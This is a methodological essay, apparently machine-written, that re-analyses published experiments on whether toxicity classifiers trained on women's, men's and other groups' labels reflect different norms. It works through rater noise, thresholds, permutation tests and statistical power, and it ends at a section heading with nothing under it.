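Almost every classifier missed more than half of the toxic comments, whichever group's labels it was tested on. Binns and colleagues noted that classifiers trained on women's labels and those trained on men's were both less sensitive when tested on women's labels than on men's. They did not break the scores down further, but simple arithmetic on the four scores that involve only women and men separates three quantities.

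The training effect is the difference between two rows, averaged over the test groups. The test effect is the difference between two columns, averaged over the training groups. The own-group advantage is the mean score of classifiers on their own group's labels minus their mean score on other groups' labels. With *w* for women and *m* for men, the sensitivities give:

Training effect (women-trained minus men-trained) = ½[*M*(*w*,*w*) + *M*(*w*,*m*)] − ½[*M*(*m*,*w*) + *M*(*m*,*m*)] = 0.447 − 0.442 = **0.005**

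Test effect (men's labels minus women's labels) = ½[*M*(*w*,*m*) + *M*(*m*,*m*)] − ½[*M*(*w*,*w*) + *M*(*m*,*w*)] = 0.4655 − 0.4235 = **0.042**

Own-group advantage = ½[*M*(*w*,*w*) + *M*(*m*,*m*)] − ½[*M*(*w*,*m*) + *M*(*m*,*w*)] = 0.4455 − 0.4435 = **0.002**

Out of every 1,000 comments that a group labeled toxic, the classifiers caught 42 fewer when the test labels came from women than when they came from men. Changing whose labels trained the classifier made a difference of five comments. Classifiers caught two more comments when tested on labels from the group whose labels they were trained on. Because the published scores have only three decimals, that advantage could be anywhere from one to three comments.

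| Score | Training effect | Test effect | Own-group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| Specificity | −0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.0015 |

Classifiers trained on women's labels had slightly higher sensitivity and slightly lower specificity than those trained on men's labels, whether they were tested on women's labels or men's. The simplest reading is that they flagged a few more comments overall, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity against anyone's labels. If they had learned women's standards, one would expect higher sensitivity on women's labels, but not necessarily on men's.

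### Missed comments and false alarms

Binns and colleagues wrote that both kinds of classifier could be considered unfair to women because they produced more false positives on women's labels, meaning they were more likely to flag speech that women did not find offensive. The published scores show this difference, but it is tiny. On average, the classifiers flagged 2.6% of the comments women labelled non-toxic and 2.4% of those men labelled non-toxic. They missed 57.7% of the comments women labelled toxic and 53.5% of those men labelled toxic.

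The two descriptions imply opposite changes for a platform that wants to serve women better. It should flag fewer comments if the main problem is false positives, but if the main problem is missed comments, it should flag more or find out what kind of comment it is missing.

The mistake may come from the rating scale, which Binns and colleagues probably read backwards. If women were more lenient than the classifiers, one would expect false positives, but the women were probably the stricter group. Goyal and colleagues repeat the claim that women gave lower toxicity ratings in this dataset, though they add that the difference could have several causes.

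The published scores offer some independent support for the view that women were stricter. A classifier flags the same comments whichever labels it is scored against, so its correct flags and false alarms must add up to the same total on women's labels as on men's. If women labelled 12% of the test comments toxic, the women-trained classifiers flag 0.12 × 0.427 + 0.88 × 0.027, or 7.5%, of all comments. For the scores on men's labels to give the same 7.5%, men must have labelled only about 11.1% toxic. The same calculation for the men-trained classifiers gives 11.4%.

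This assumes that the women's and men's test labels cover the same comments, as the design implies. The 12% is only an example, but any figure above about 6% would make women the stricter group, and Liu and colleagues found that women called 16.4% of comments in this collection toxic.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how common toxic comments are where the classifier will run. In 10,000 comments of which 12% are toxic, the gap between the columns amounts to about 50 extra missed comments and 18 extra false alarms. If only 1% are toxic, it amounts to four extra missed comments and 20 extra false alarms. On an ordinary discussion page, false alarms could therefore cause more of the disagreement with women than missed comments do, but the difference in specificity is so small that rounding could change that estimate considerably.

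### Why the balanced classifiers flag more

The balanced classifiers had the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity on both women's and men's labels. This suggests they did not learn a compromise between the two groups' standards, which should have put their scores between those of the women-trained and men-trained classifiers. Averaged over the two sets of labels, sensitivity was 0.475 for the balanced classifiers, 0.447 for the women-trained ones and 0.442 for the men-trained ones. Mixing the raters changed sensitivity about six times as much as switching from male to female raters did.

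Binns and colleagues report the higher sensitivity without explaining it. One possible cause, unrelated to men's or women's norms, is that they drew ratings with replacement. Ten draws from the few women who rated a comment often repeated the same people, whereas a balanced mix could include more distinct raters. Labels that depend less on one or two people are easier to learn from, and a classifier that learns clearer patterns will score more comments high enough to flag. Al Kuwatly and colleagues avoided the problem by using six different raters for every label, mixed or not.

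On women's labels, the balanced classifiers caught 2.5 percentage points more of the toxic comments than the women-trained ones, but they also wrongly flagged 3.2% of the non-toxic comments instead of 2.7%. On a site where one comment in a hundred is toxic, that would mean catching two or three more toxic comments per 10,000 and wrongly flagging about 50 more non-toxic ones. Lowering the threshold of the women-trained classifiers would probably have had a similar effect, so the result is weak evidence that mixed training serves both groups better.

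The balanced classifiers' scores on balanced labels, 0.546 and 0.953, are inconsistent with the rest of the table, so they need particular caution. If women's labels again mark 12% of comments as toxic, the women-trained classifiers' scores imply that the balanced labels mark 12.5%. With those shares, the balanced classifiers' scores on women's labels imply that they flag 8.2% of all comments, but their scores on balanced labels imply 10.9%. Replacing the 12% with any other share doesn't remove the contradiction. Either the balanced classifiers were tested on different comments in that one case, or the figures contain an error. The three terms calculated above don't depend on these scores.

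### Comparing the word weights

A score matrix shows how often a classifier agrees with a group, but not which comments or words they disagree about. Logistic regression allows a further comparison because researchers can read its weights directly. Binns and colleagues averaged each weight over the ten classifiers trained on women's labels and over the ten trained on men's. They then compared the words and word pairs most strongly associated with toxicity, those with weights above 2.

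The two lists overlapped heavily and were mostly swear words, slurs and insults such as "idiot", "moron" and "pathetic". The strongest terms tended to have larger weights in the men-trained classifiers. Few terms had larger weights in the women-trained classifiers, and those differences were small.

Inconsistent labels shrink a classifier's weights, so larger weights on swear words in the classifier trained on men's labels don't prove that men are more offended by swearing. Suppose a group labels 90% of comments containing "idiot" toxic and 10% of all others. In a logistic regression whose only feature is whether that word is present, the weight is the difference in log-odds, ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.1/0.9), or about 4.4. If careless raters then flip one label in ten at random, the shares become 82% and 18%, and the weight falls to about 3.0 even though the group's opinion of the word hasn't changed.

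Strictness can have the same effect. If women also object to condescending comments that contain no insults, an insult is less useful for predicting which comments they label toxic. A classifier trained on women's labels can then give insults a smaller weight, even if women object to insults as often as men do.

Under either explanation, most weights should shrink together, which is roughly what Binns and colleagues found. A difference in norms about particular words would be easier to recognise if some terms had clearly larger weights for women and others for men. A researcher could look for this pattern by rescaling each classifier's weights to the same average size and then comparing how the terms rank.

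### What the three terms can indicate

The next table shows how different causes affect the terms, using two invented groups, A and B, and 100 test comments. In the first two cases, each classifier has learned its own group's labels perfectly. In the third, the groups share a standard under which ten comments are toxic, and both classifiers have learned it, but B's raters missed two of those ten and wrongly marked two others as toxic. The scores are sensitivities.

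| Invented case | A-trained on A / B | B-trained on A / B | Training effect (A minus B) | Test effect (A minus B) | Own-group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group labels ten comments toxic, and five are the same | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A labels twenty toxic, including all ten that B does | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same standard, but B's test labels contain mistakes | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

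A large test effect means that classifiers reproduce one group's labels worse than another's, whichever group's labels they were trained on. Binns and colleagues define a classifier as biased towards men if it fits men's labels better than women's. Measured by sensitivity, even the classifiers trained on women's labels were biased in this way. They can't have inherited the bias from male raters, since no men labelled their training data. The cause could be that women disagreed more with one another, that they objected to subtler comments, or that a word-counting model can't detect what they objected to.

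A training effect means that classifiers trained on one group's labels score higher when tested on every group's labels. If the score is sensitivity alone, the higher-scoring classifier may just be flagging more content, so researchers need to check whether specificity falls. Even if both improve, the likely reason is that the group labels more consistently, which does not show that it applies a distinct standard.

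Al Kuwatly and colleagues scored each group's 20 classifiers on mixed labels and used a significance test to check whether the two sets of F1 scores came from the same distribution. They intended to treat a significant difference as evidence that the groups hold different norms. But scores on a single set of test labels can show only that the classifiers differ. If one group's raters were more careful, its classifiers would score higher even if both groups held the same norms.

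**Own-group advantage** is the most informative of the three measures about norms, because neither a generally better classifier nor a generally easier set of labels can produce it alone. Row and column differences cancel because each group contributes equally to the scores on and off the diagonal, which is true only if the matrix is complete. With three or more groups, researchers should also look at each group separately, because the average can hide one group's large advantage.

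Psychologists who study emotion face the same problem when they ask whether people read faces from their own culture better. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* recounts a study in which both South Asian and White Canadians were more accurate on South Asian faces, and White participants were more accurate overall. Testing only South Asian participants would have appeared to show an advantage for faces from their own group. David Matsumoto therefore argued that participants from every culture must judge faces from every culture, which is equivalent to filling in the whole score matrix.

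An own-group advantage doesn't prove a difference in norms. Researchers usually split the comments into training and test sets but let the same people rate both. If a few raters supply much of a group's data, a classifier can do well on the group's test labels by learning those raters' personal habits. Using different raters from the same group for the test labels would rule this out. Members of a group may also share a misunderstanding, such as of slang that non-native speakers rarely encounter, and a classifier can learn that as easily as a shared norm.

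A small own-group advantage doesn't prove that the groups agree, either. If women were simply stricter than men and the classifiers had learned this perfectly, all three terms would be equally large on sensitivity, as in the second invented case. In the Wikipedia experiment, the training effect and own-group advantage were far smaller than the test effect, so the classifiers learned very little of what distinguished women's labels from men's. Much of the difference may have been noise, or it may have depended on tone and context, which are mostly lost when a model only counts words and pairs of words.

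An own-group advantage of 0.002 also needs a baseline. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) uses a suitable control for models that receive the rater's demographic traits along with the comment. The researchers shuffle the traits, which keeps their overall distribution but breaks the link between each rater's traits and labels. They count only the gain over this shuffled version as evidence that the traits are informative. The equivalent in cross-evaluation would be to assign the raters to two groups at random, retrain and retest the classifiers, and see how often an advantage of 0.002 appears between groups that differ only by chance.

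## Telling a difference in norms from noise, thresholds and chance

Cross-evaluation can give different scores to two groups with the same norms, or the same scores to two groups with different norms. Either result can come from having too few raters per comment, from the classifiers' thresholds, or from chance in who did the rating.

### Identical norms, unequal labels

Suppose women and men have the same opinions about a set of comments. One comment in ten is nasty, and 70% of each group would call it toxic. The rest are mild, and only 10% of each group would call any given one toxic. A classifier flags every nasty comment and no mild ones, so it matches the majority opinion in both groups on every comment.

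If only one woman labels each comment, the comments labeled toxic are nasty ones, which make up 7% of the total (0.1 × 0.7), and mild ones, which make up 9% (0.9 × 0.1). The classifier flags the 7% and misses the 9%, so its sensitivity on the women's labels is 0.07/0.16, or 44%. If seven men vote on each comment, stray toxic votes rarely form a majority, and the same classifier has a sensitivity of 97% on the men's labels.

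| Raters per comment | Share labelled toxic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 9.1% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 9.0% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A researcher who saw these scores might conclude that the classifier was biased towards men. The women would also look stricter, because their labels mark 16% of comments as toxic and the men's only 9%. Sensitivity falls much further than specificity because mild comments are so common that even a low rate of stray votes causes many of them to be labelled toxic.

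Noise in the training labels can do less damage. A classifier trained on thousands of single-rater labels can still learn that nasty comments get a toxic label 70% of the time and mild ones 10%. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag exactly the nasty ones. If the women's and men's classifiers both learned this, the score matrix would show a large test effect but no other effect.

### Ten ratings from two people

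Resampling can give every group the same number of ratings per comment, but it adds no new opinions. Binns and colleagues drew ten ratings per gender with replacement, so if only two women had rated a comment, all ten of the women's ratings came from those two.

Let *s*² be the variance of individual ratings of a comment within a group. If *n* different people rated the comment, the average of ten draws has a variance of

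*s*²/*n* + *s*²(*n* − 1)/(10*n*)

The first term comes from which *n* people happened to do the rating, and drawing more times does not reduce it. The second comes from which of their ratings happened to be drawn. With two raters the total is 0.55*s*², slightly worse than the 0.50*s*² from simply averaging their two original ratings. With six raters the total is 0.25*s*². Ratings from ten different people would give 0.10*s*².

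Binns and colleagues report fewer female than male raters per comment. Based on each gender's share of the raters, about three women and between five and six men would have rated a typical comment. The variance is 0.40*s*² for three raters, so the women's averages were probably much noisier than the men's. This could explain why every classifier had lower sensitivity on women's labels than on men's but nearly the same specificity, since noise also lowers sensitivity much more than specificity in the invented example.

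This is only a possible explanation, since women may also have objected to milder comments that are harder to detect. Someone could test the two explanations by repeating the experiment with equal numbers of different women and men rating each comment. The researchers have published their code and data.

The formula also supports the idea that the balanced classifiers flagged more because their labels came from more people. A balanced average of five draws from two women and five from six men would have a variance of about 0.23*s*², lower than for either gender alone.

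### The highest score a classifier could reach

Noisy labels limit how well any classifier can score. The limit depends on label reliability, which is how closely a group's labels would repeat if other members of the same group had done the rating. For averaged ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of *k* raters from the correlation *ρ*₁ between two single raters:

*ρ*ₖ = *kρ*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*₁)

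*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark that has people rate drawings, uses the formula to decide how many raters it needs. In an earlier collection of drawings, two people's creativity ratings correlated at 0.39, but the average of eight people's ratings had a reliability of 0.84.

Krippendorff's alpha is close enough to *ρ*₁ for a rough calculation. With three women and six men per comment, the alphas in the Wikipedia experiment (0.47 and 0.49) imply that the average ratings have reliabilities of about 0.73 for women and 0.85 for men. The highest possible correlation with a set of averages is the square root of their reliability, so a perfect model of each gender's opinions would correlate at only about 0.85 with women's averages and 0.92 with men's. Most of that gap comes from the difference in the number of raters, not the difference in alpha.

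Researchers can correct a correlation for unreliable ratings by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), two sets of expert ratings of counselling sessions correlated at only 0.57. One set had a reliability of 0.82 and the other about 0.53, so the corrected correlation is 0.57/√(0.82 × 0.53), or about 0.86. The experts were probably judging much the same thing.

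For toxic and non-toxic labels, a researcher can estimate the ceiling directly by dividing a group's raters into two halves, computing labels from each half, and scoring one set against the other. In the invented example, a perfect classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.70 on the women's labels and 0.98 on the men's. If a real classifier scores 0.65 and 0.80, it is 75% of the way from chance (0.50) to the ceiling for women, but only 63% for men. It therefore seems to fit women better after this adjustment, even though its raw score is higher for men.

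Dividing by an estimated ceiling can produce large errors when the estimate is small and uncertain. The adjustment also treats all disagreement within a group as noise. If half the women in a dataset object to swearing and the other half don't, their labels will be unreliable even though each woman applies a consistent standard.

### Thresholds and base rates

Some groups differ mainly in how much they tolerate. In a version of the earlier invented example, both groups would rank the 100 comments in the same order from worst to mildest, but A labels twenty toxic, including all ten that B does. B's classifier misses half of the comments A objects to, while A's catches everything B objects to but has a specificity of only 0.89 on B's labels.

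The own-group advantage in this example is 0.15 in balanced accuracy. Suppose the researcher then re-tunes every classifier's threshold for each test group. On B's labels, A's classifier gets a higher threshold and flags only the worst ten comments. On A's labels, B's classifier gets a lower threshold and flags twenty. All four scores become 1.00 and the advantage falls to zero, although A still objects to twice as many comments as B.

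Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, re-tuned thresholds in this way. They trained classifiers to predict whether a moderator should treat two similar comments about different social groups alike. Before each test, they chose the threshold that maximised balanced accuracy on validation data from the test group, because one label was more common than the other. Re-tuning suits a study of whether groups would rank the examples differently, but it removes most of any difference that comes only from one group being stricter.

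Using the same threshold for every classifier can make norms appear to differ when they don't. In the example with identical norms, a classifier trained on single-rater labels gives nasty comments a score of about 0.70, and one trained on seven-person majorities gives them about 0.87. With a threshold of 0.8, the first flags nothing and the second flags every nasty comment. It is better to set each classifier's threshold on its training group's labels, for instance so that it flags the same share of comments as the group does, and keep it fixed for every test. This preserves differences in strictness, provided that the groups have equal numbers of raters per comment. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so reporting it as well shows whether the classifiers also rank comments differently.

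The mix of comments also affects measured sensitivity and specificity when labels are unreliable. With perfectly reliable labels, neither measure would change as toxic comments became rarer. But with one rater per comment, the classifier in the example has a sensitivity of 64% if a fifth of the comments are toxic, 44% if a tenth are, and 7% if a hundredth are. The same classifier could therefore score very differently against groups that rated different comments, even if those groups didn't disagree about anything.

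### What repeated training runs can test

Training a neural network involves chance, so researchers often train many copies and compare the scores. The significance test that Al Kuwatly and colleagues applied to their 20 classifiers per group was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is

*D* = max |*F*_A(*x*) − *F*_B(*x*)|

where *F*_A(*x*) is the share of group A's runs that score *x* or less, and *F*_B(*x*) is the same share for group B. If A's runs all score higher than B's, *D* is 1. The *p*-value is the probability of a *D* at least this large if both sets of scores came from the same distribution.

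Suppose A's 20 runs all score between 0.851 and 0.853 and B's 20 all score between 0.848 and 0.850. The *p*-value is about one in 69 billion, although the gap is only 0.003. With five runs per group and the same complete separation, it is 0.008. Going from five runs to 20 takes more computing time but adds no new ratings. The tiny *p*-value means that retraining on the same data would very likely give the same result, but it is weak evidence about whether other women and men would produce the same gap.

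Al Kuwatly and colleagues redrew the six raters for each run, which captures some of the missing uncertainty. But they drew only from people who had already rated the comment. If exactly six women rated it, every run uses the same six. If eight did, redrawing captures only about a quarter of the variance that drawing new women would. The problem is worse when raters are drawn with replacement from only two people. The ten sets of labels then differ only because of the second term in the variance formula, which is 0.05*s*² out of a total of 0.55*s*².

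Lerner and colleagues varied the train–test split over 20 runs. Using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, they found significant differences between classifiers for gender, race and age, but the classifiers did not usually do best on their own group's labels. A significant difference between classifiers therefore does not imply a clear own-group advantage.

### Shuffling the raters

Retraining on randomly formed groups, the control suggested above for the Wikipedia experiment, tests an own-group advantage more directly. The researcher keeps every rating as it is and shuffles the group memberships among the raters, which preserves the size of each group. After *B* shuffles, the *p*-value is

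*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *B*)

where *b* is the number of shuffles with an advantage at least as large as the real one. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.01.

The researcher has to shuffle group labels between raters, not between single ratings. A prolific rater's habits then stay together in one group and inflate the shuffled advantages as well as the real one. Shuffling the labels of single ratings would scatter those habits over both groups and make the real advantage look more significant than it is. Each shuffle should also repeat the steps of selecting comments and drawing raters. If men and women differ in age, the researcher can shuffle gender only among raters of similar age, so that an effect of age isn't mistaken for an effect of gender.

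With 20 runs per group, 99 shuffles of two groups require training 3,960 classifiers. That is feasible for logistic regression but takes a lot of computing power for large neural networks. Using fewer runs saves time, but the researcher should average over the same number of runs for the real groups as for the shuffled ones.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used a similar control with 5,002 raters from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. The baseline was a neural network with a separate output for each rater. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, and a third had the same layers but assigned raters to them at random. For raters aged 18 to 24, macro-F1 was 59.4 without group layers, 60.4 with the real groups and 60.5 with the random ones. Without the random version, the one-point gain could have been mistaken for evidence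 that young raters share a standard.

Grouping raters by gender, age, education or sexual orientation never did significantly better than grouping them at random. However, the network had already learned from each rater's own labels, so knowing the rater's group may have added nothing new. Cross-evaluation combines many people's ratings, so it could reveal a shared tendency that is too small to help predict individuals' ratings.

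### Comparing agreement without training a classifier

Shuffling takes much less computation when there is no model to train. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else. It measures agreement within the group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with outsiders with a version of alpha that pairs raters from different groups. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. *GRASP* then shuffles the raters' demographic profiles to see what ratios arise by chance.

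Nearly the same ratio can be significant in one dataset and not in another. Men among the 104 reliable raters of DICES-350 had a ratio of 1.071, which was not significant because random groups produced it too often. Raters aged 18 to 30 in D3, a collection of social media comments with 4,309 raters from 21 countries, had a ratio of 1.068, which was significant. Asian women in DICES-350 had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with other raters far more than with one another. Labels based on their majority vote would be a poor guide to any standard they share.

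Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) show in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that pooling ratings over comments can also hide opposing differences between groups. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic to the same degree, the two groups have the same average rating. They instead measure the polarisation of each comment, meaning how far its ratings form separate peaks. They compare the polarisation within real groups to that within random groups of the same sizes, and only then combine the results across comments. They found that this takes no more than 20 raters per comment.

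They also tried every possible group of at least three raters on comments with five or six ratings. For some comments, every group was polarised, so no trait, recorded or not, could account for the disagreement among those raters. They found no such comments in DICES, but the number of raters may explain much of this difference. If 123 people choose among three answers, at least 41 of them must give the same one, so there is always an unpolarised group.

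### Testing many groups and resampling the data

Researchers rarely test only one grouping. Four traits and three scores give twelve tests, and if the tests are independent and no group differs, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 here. No result could meet that threshold with 99 shuffles, because the smallest possible *p*-value would be 0.01. Each test would need at least 239 shuffles.

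The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The researcher sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th *p*-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, and counts the first *k* as significant. If the three smallest of twelve are 0.003, 0.008 and 0.012 and the rest are large, all three pass, whereas only the first passes Bonferroni. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups in DICES-350, including combinations of race and gender. Six had a significant ratio before this correction, but most of those were no longer significant after it.

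A *p*-value doesn't measure how large an advantage is likely to be. To estimate that, a researcher can use a bootstrap, drawing comments and raters with replacement many times, repeating the analysis on each draw and reporting the range of results. The researcher needs to separate training and test comments before resampling, or copies of the same comment can end up in both.

The bootstrap must also account for people rating more than one comment. A strict rater shifts many labels in the same direction, so a thousand ratings from fifty people carry less information than a thousand ratings from a thousand people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated a perfect model and a copy with 30% of its responses changed at random. With 5,000 ratings from DICES-350, the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy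 was 0.019 when they redrew raters separately for every conversation and 0.045 when they redrew people together with all their ratings. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the same five people rated each batch of 20 comments. Keeping these batches together increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

The division into training and test data also adds uncertainty. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* reports results for 1,400 random divisions of Measuring Hate Speech. With two classes, the benefit of knowing the raters' traits correlated at −0.885 with how much raters disagreed about the training comments. A researcher using only one division could have found a benefit or none, depending on which comments were in the training data.

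### How many raters and comments are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Tests for differences in group norms often have low power because members of the same group differ so much from each other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* and found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Pairs of raters agreed on 63% to 71% of labels overall, and sharing a demographic group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

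Averaging reduces individual variation but not a group's shared tendency. If a trait explains 6.2% of the variation, averaging six raters per group reduces the other 93.8% to 15.6%, still two and a half times the group's part. The two become equal at about 15 raters per group. Most datasets have far fewer, so a comparison that finds no difference between groups may have had little chance of finding one.

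Adding comments also helps. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, found that extra items help more when researchers score a model against the majority vote, and extra raters help more when they want the full range of opinion. They write that reliable results often take more than ten raters per item, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers divide them well between items and raters. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found a higher requirement. In their simulations of two models, a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to show a significant difference in mean absolute error. More ratings are needed as the models become more similar, and classifiers trained on women's and men's labels may be very similar. Each group also needs its own ratings,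 so comparing two groups takes roughly twice as many.

An own-group advantage can depend on surprisingly few comments. For two groups and plain accuracy, it equals

(*a* − *b*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of test comments. The classifiers and the groups both disagree on *a* + *b* of these. On *a* of them each classifier matches its own group, and on *b* each matches the other group. Every other comment cancels out.

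Al Kuwatly and colleagues had 1,100 test comments for gender. Suppose their classifiers disagreed on 5% of the comments and the groups' labels differed on 10%. If these disagreements were unrelated, both would occur on only five or six comments. Even if there were five and each classifier matched its own group's label on all of them, a simple sign test would give a *p*-value of 0.06. A researcher would need about 50 such comments to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a tendency for classifiers to match their own groups on 70% of them. At the same rates, that means around 10,000 test comments, before allowing for the fact that the same people rated many of them.

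A researcher can do this kind of calculation before paying any raters. *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, by Basile, Sarvazyan and González, offers software that simulates an evaluation and estimates the smallest difference it could detect. They write that many evaluations of language-processing systems have too little power, which leads researchers to overstate improvements. When a test has low power, the differences that reach significance tend to be those that chance has exaggerated.

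## What later studies found for gender, language, age, race and politics

After Binns and colleagues, researchers split raters by first language, age, education, race and politics as well as gender. They often found that classifiers trained on one group's labels scored higher than those trained on another's, but they found much less often that each group's classifiers did best on that group's own labels.

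### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

In their 2020 experiment, Al Kuwatly and colleagues used labels for personal attacks on Wikipedia, with each label based on six raters. They set aside a fifth of the comments for testing and trained 20 classifiers on each set of labels.

The classifiers were copies of DistilBERT, a compact version of the neural network BERT. BERT first learns general patterns of English from a large body of unlabelled text, so it needs fewer labelled examples than a classifier trained from scratch. This helped because the training sets were small, ranging from 2,038 comments for first language to 6,782 for age, with gender and education in between.

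The table gives average F1 scores. In each row, Group A is the group that labelled more comments as attacks, according to the rates Liu and colleagues reported for the whole collection.

| Groups (A / B) | A-trained on A / B | B-trained on A / B | Mixed-trained on A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 0.859 / 0.846 | 0.855 / 0.850 | 0.862 / 0.856 |
| Native / non-native English speakers | 0.814 / 0.818 | 0.768 / 0.786 | 0.783 / 0.778 |
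| Over 30 / under 30 | 0.870 / 0.858 | 0.833 / 0.853 | 0.860 / 0.860 |
| High school or less / above | 0.885 / 0.861 | 0.839 / 0.830 | 0.847 / 0.836 |

These scores give the following terms. The training and test effects are A minus B, and the last column is the *p*-value from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on mixed labels.

| Trait | Training effect | Test effect | Own-group advantage | *p*-value |
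|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| First language | 0.039 | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Age | 0.021 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.00000001 |
| Education | 0.0385 | 0.0165 | 0.0075 | 0.0000001 |

Al Kuwatly and colleagues concluded that a rater's gender does not significantly affect how they label personal attacks, but that their first language, age and education do. The test compares classifiers on one set of labels, so it mostly measures training effects.

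Gender is the only trait for which each group's classifiers did better than the other group's on their own group's labels, although a lead of 0.004 could easily be due to chance. For the other three traits, one group's classifiers did better on both sets of labels. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels led by 0.046 on those labels and by 0.032 on non-native speakers' labels. The own-group advantage for age comes entirely from the older raters' labels, where the over-30 classifiers led by 0.037, since they also led by 0.005 on the younger raters' labels.

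The *p*-values don't rank the traits by the size of the difference either. With 20 runs per group, the *p*-value for age corresponds to a *D* of 0.9, so the two sets of scores hardly overlapped. For first language, *D* was about 0.6, even though the average gap on mixed labels was the largest of the four, at 0.052. First language had the fewest test comments (509), which probably made the scores vary more from run to run.

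For all three traits with a significant difference, classifiers trained on the stricter group's labels performed better. This may be because stricter labels give a classifier more examples of attacks. Suppose native speakers label 20% of comments as attacks and non-native speakers label 14.4%, the same as the shares of individual ratings in the whole collection. The 2,038 training comments would then include about 410 attacks under native speakers' labels and 290 under non-native speakers' labels. A network trained on fewer attacks tends to flag fewer comments, which lowers its sensitivity on both groups' labels. Consistent with this, Al Kuwatly and colleagues found that classifiers trained on native speakers' labels were more sensitive on every test set, with hardly any difference in specificity.

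They explain the result differently, suggesting that native speakers are better at identifying personal attacks. That assumes the native speakers' labels are correct. Non-native speakers agreed with each other slightly more than native speakers did (an alpha of 0.50 against 0.46), so they probably weren't careless. They may have shared misunderstandings or been more tolerant, and the score matrix doesn't show which.

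Al Kuwatly and colleagues also write that training on mixed labels does not seem fair to all groups, but their F1 scores provide little support for this claim. For every trait, the mixed-trained classifiers' scores on the two groups' labels differed by at most 0.011, and for age they were identical.

The balanced classifiers of 2017 may have flagged more because their labels came from more people. In the later study every label came from six people, and the mixed-trained classifiers' average score was between those of the two groups for three of the four traits. For gender it was higher than both, but only by 0.0065. This is only a hint that the number of raters was responsible for the 2017 result, because F1 and sensitivity are different measures.

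### Men's and women's toxicity ratings

In 2021, other researchers reused the toxicity ratings from the 2017 experiment but replaced the word-counting classifiers with BERT. They read the rating scale correctly and concluded that women found the comments slightly more toxic than men did.

The task was easier than it would be on a real site. Half of the comments were toxic, and half of those were "very toxic". The non-toxic half came only from comments that raters had called healthy contributions, which left out comments rated between healthy and toxic. The table gives the average sensitivity over five runs.

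| | Men's labels | Women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men-trained | 0.837 | 0.768 |
| Women-trained | 0.853 | 0.799 |

As in 2017, the men-trained and women-trained classifiers both missed more of what women called toxic than of what men called toxic. The test effect is 0.062 in favour of men's labels, and the training effect is 0.023 in favour of the women-trained classifiers. The own-group advantage is 0.007, much less than the standard deviation of 0.019 between runs of the men-trained classifiers.

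The researchers suspected that offensive words were partly responsible. They had trained another BERT model to predict whether a man or a woman had called a comment toxic. It predicted "man" 67.7% of the time, although men and women had supplied equal numbers of the labels. It did so more often when a comment contained many offensive words, even though men and women had labelled such comments toxic about equally often. If a toxicity classifier also associates offensive words with men's labels, it might predict those labels more accurately than women's.

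The researchers checked this by deleting offensive words from the comments and retraining the classifiers. This is a good test, but the result doesn't support their explanation.

| Offensive words removed | Men's labels | Women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men-trained | 0.814 | 0.750 |
| Women-trained | 0.822 | 0.766 |

Every score fell by two or three points, but the test effect stayed almost the same, at 0.060. Something other than offensive words must therefore make women's labels harder to predict.

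The researchers appear to have used individual ratings as labels. If so, each label came from one person, so a shortage of women rating each comment, which may explain the 2017 gap, can't explain this one. Perhaps women objected to milder comments that are harder to detect, or more of their toxic ratings were stray ones. The six-rater experiment is weak evidence for stray ratings, because women's labels there were no harder to predict than men's. Those labels were majority votes, which remove stray ratings but keep any objection that most women share. However, that experiment also used a different task and measure, and Al Kuwatly and colleagues attribute the conflicting gender results to the task.

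### Race, age and politics

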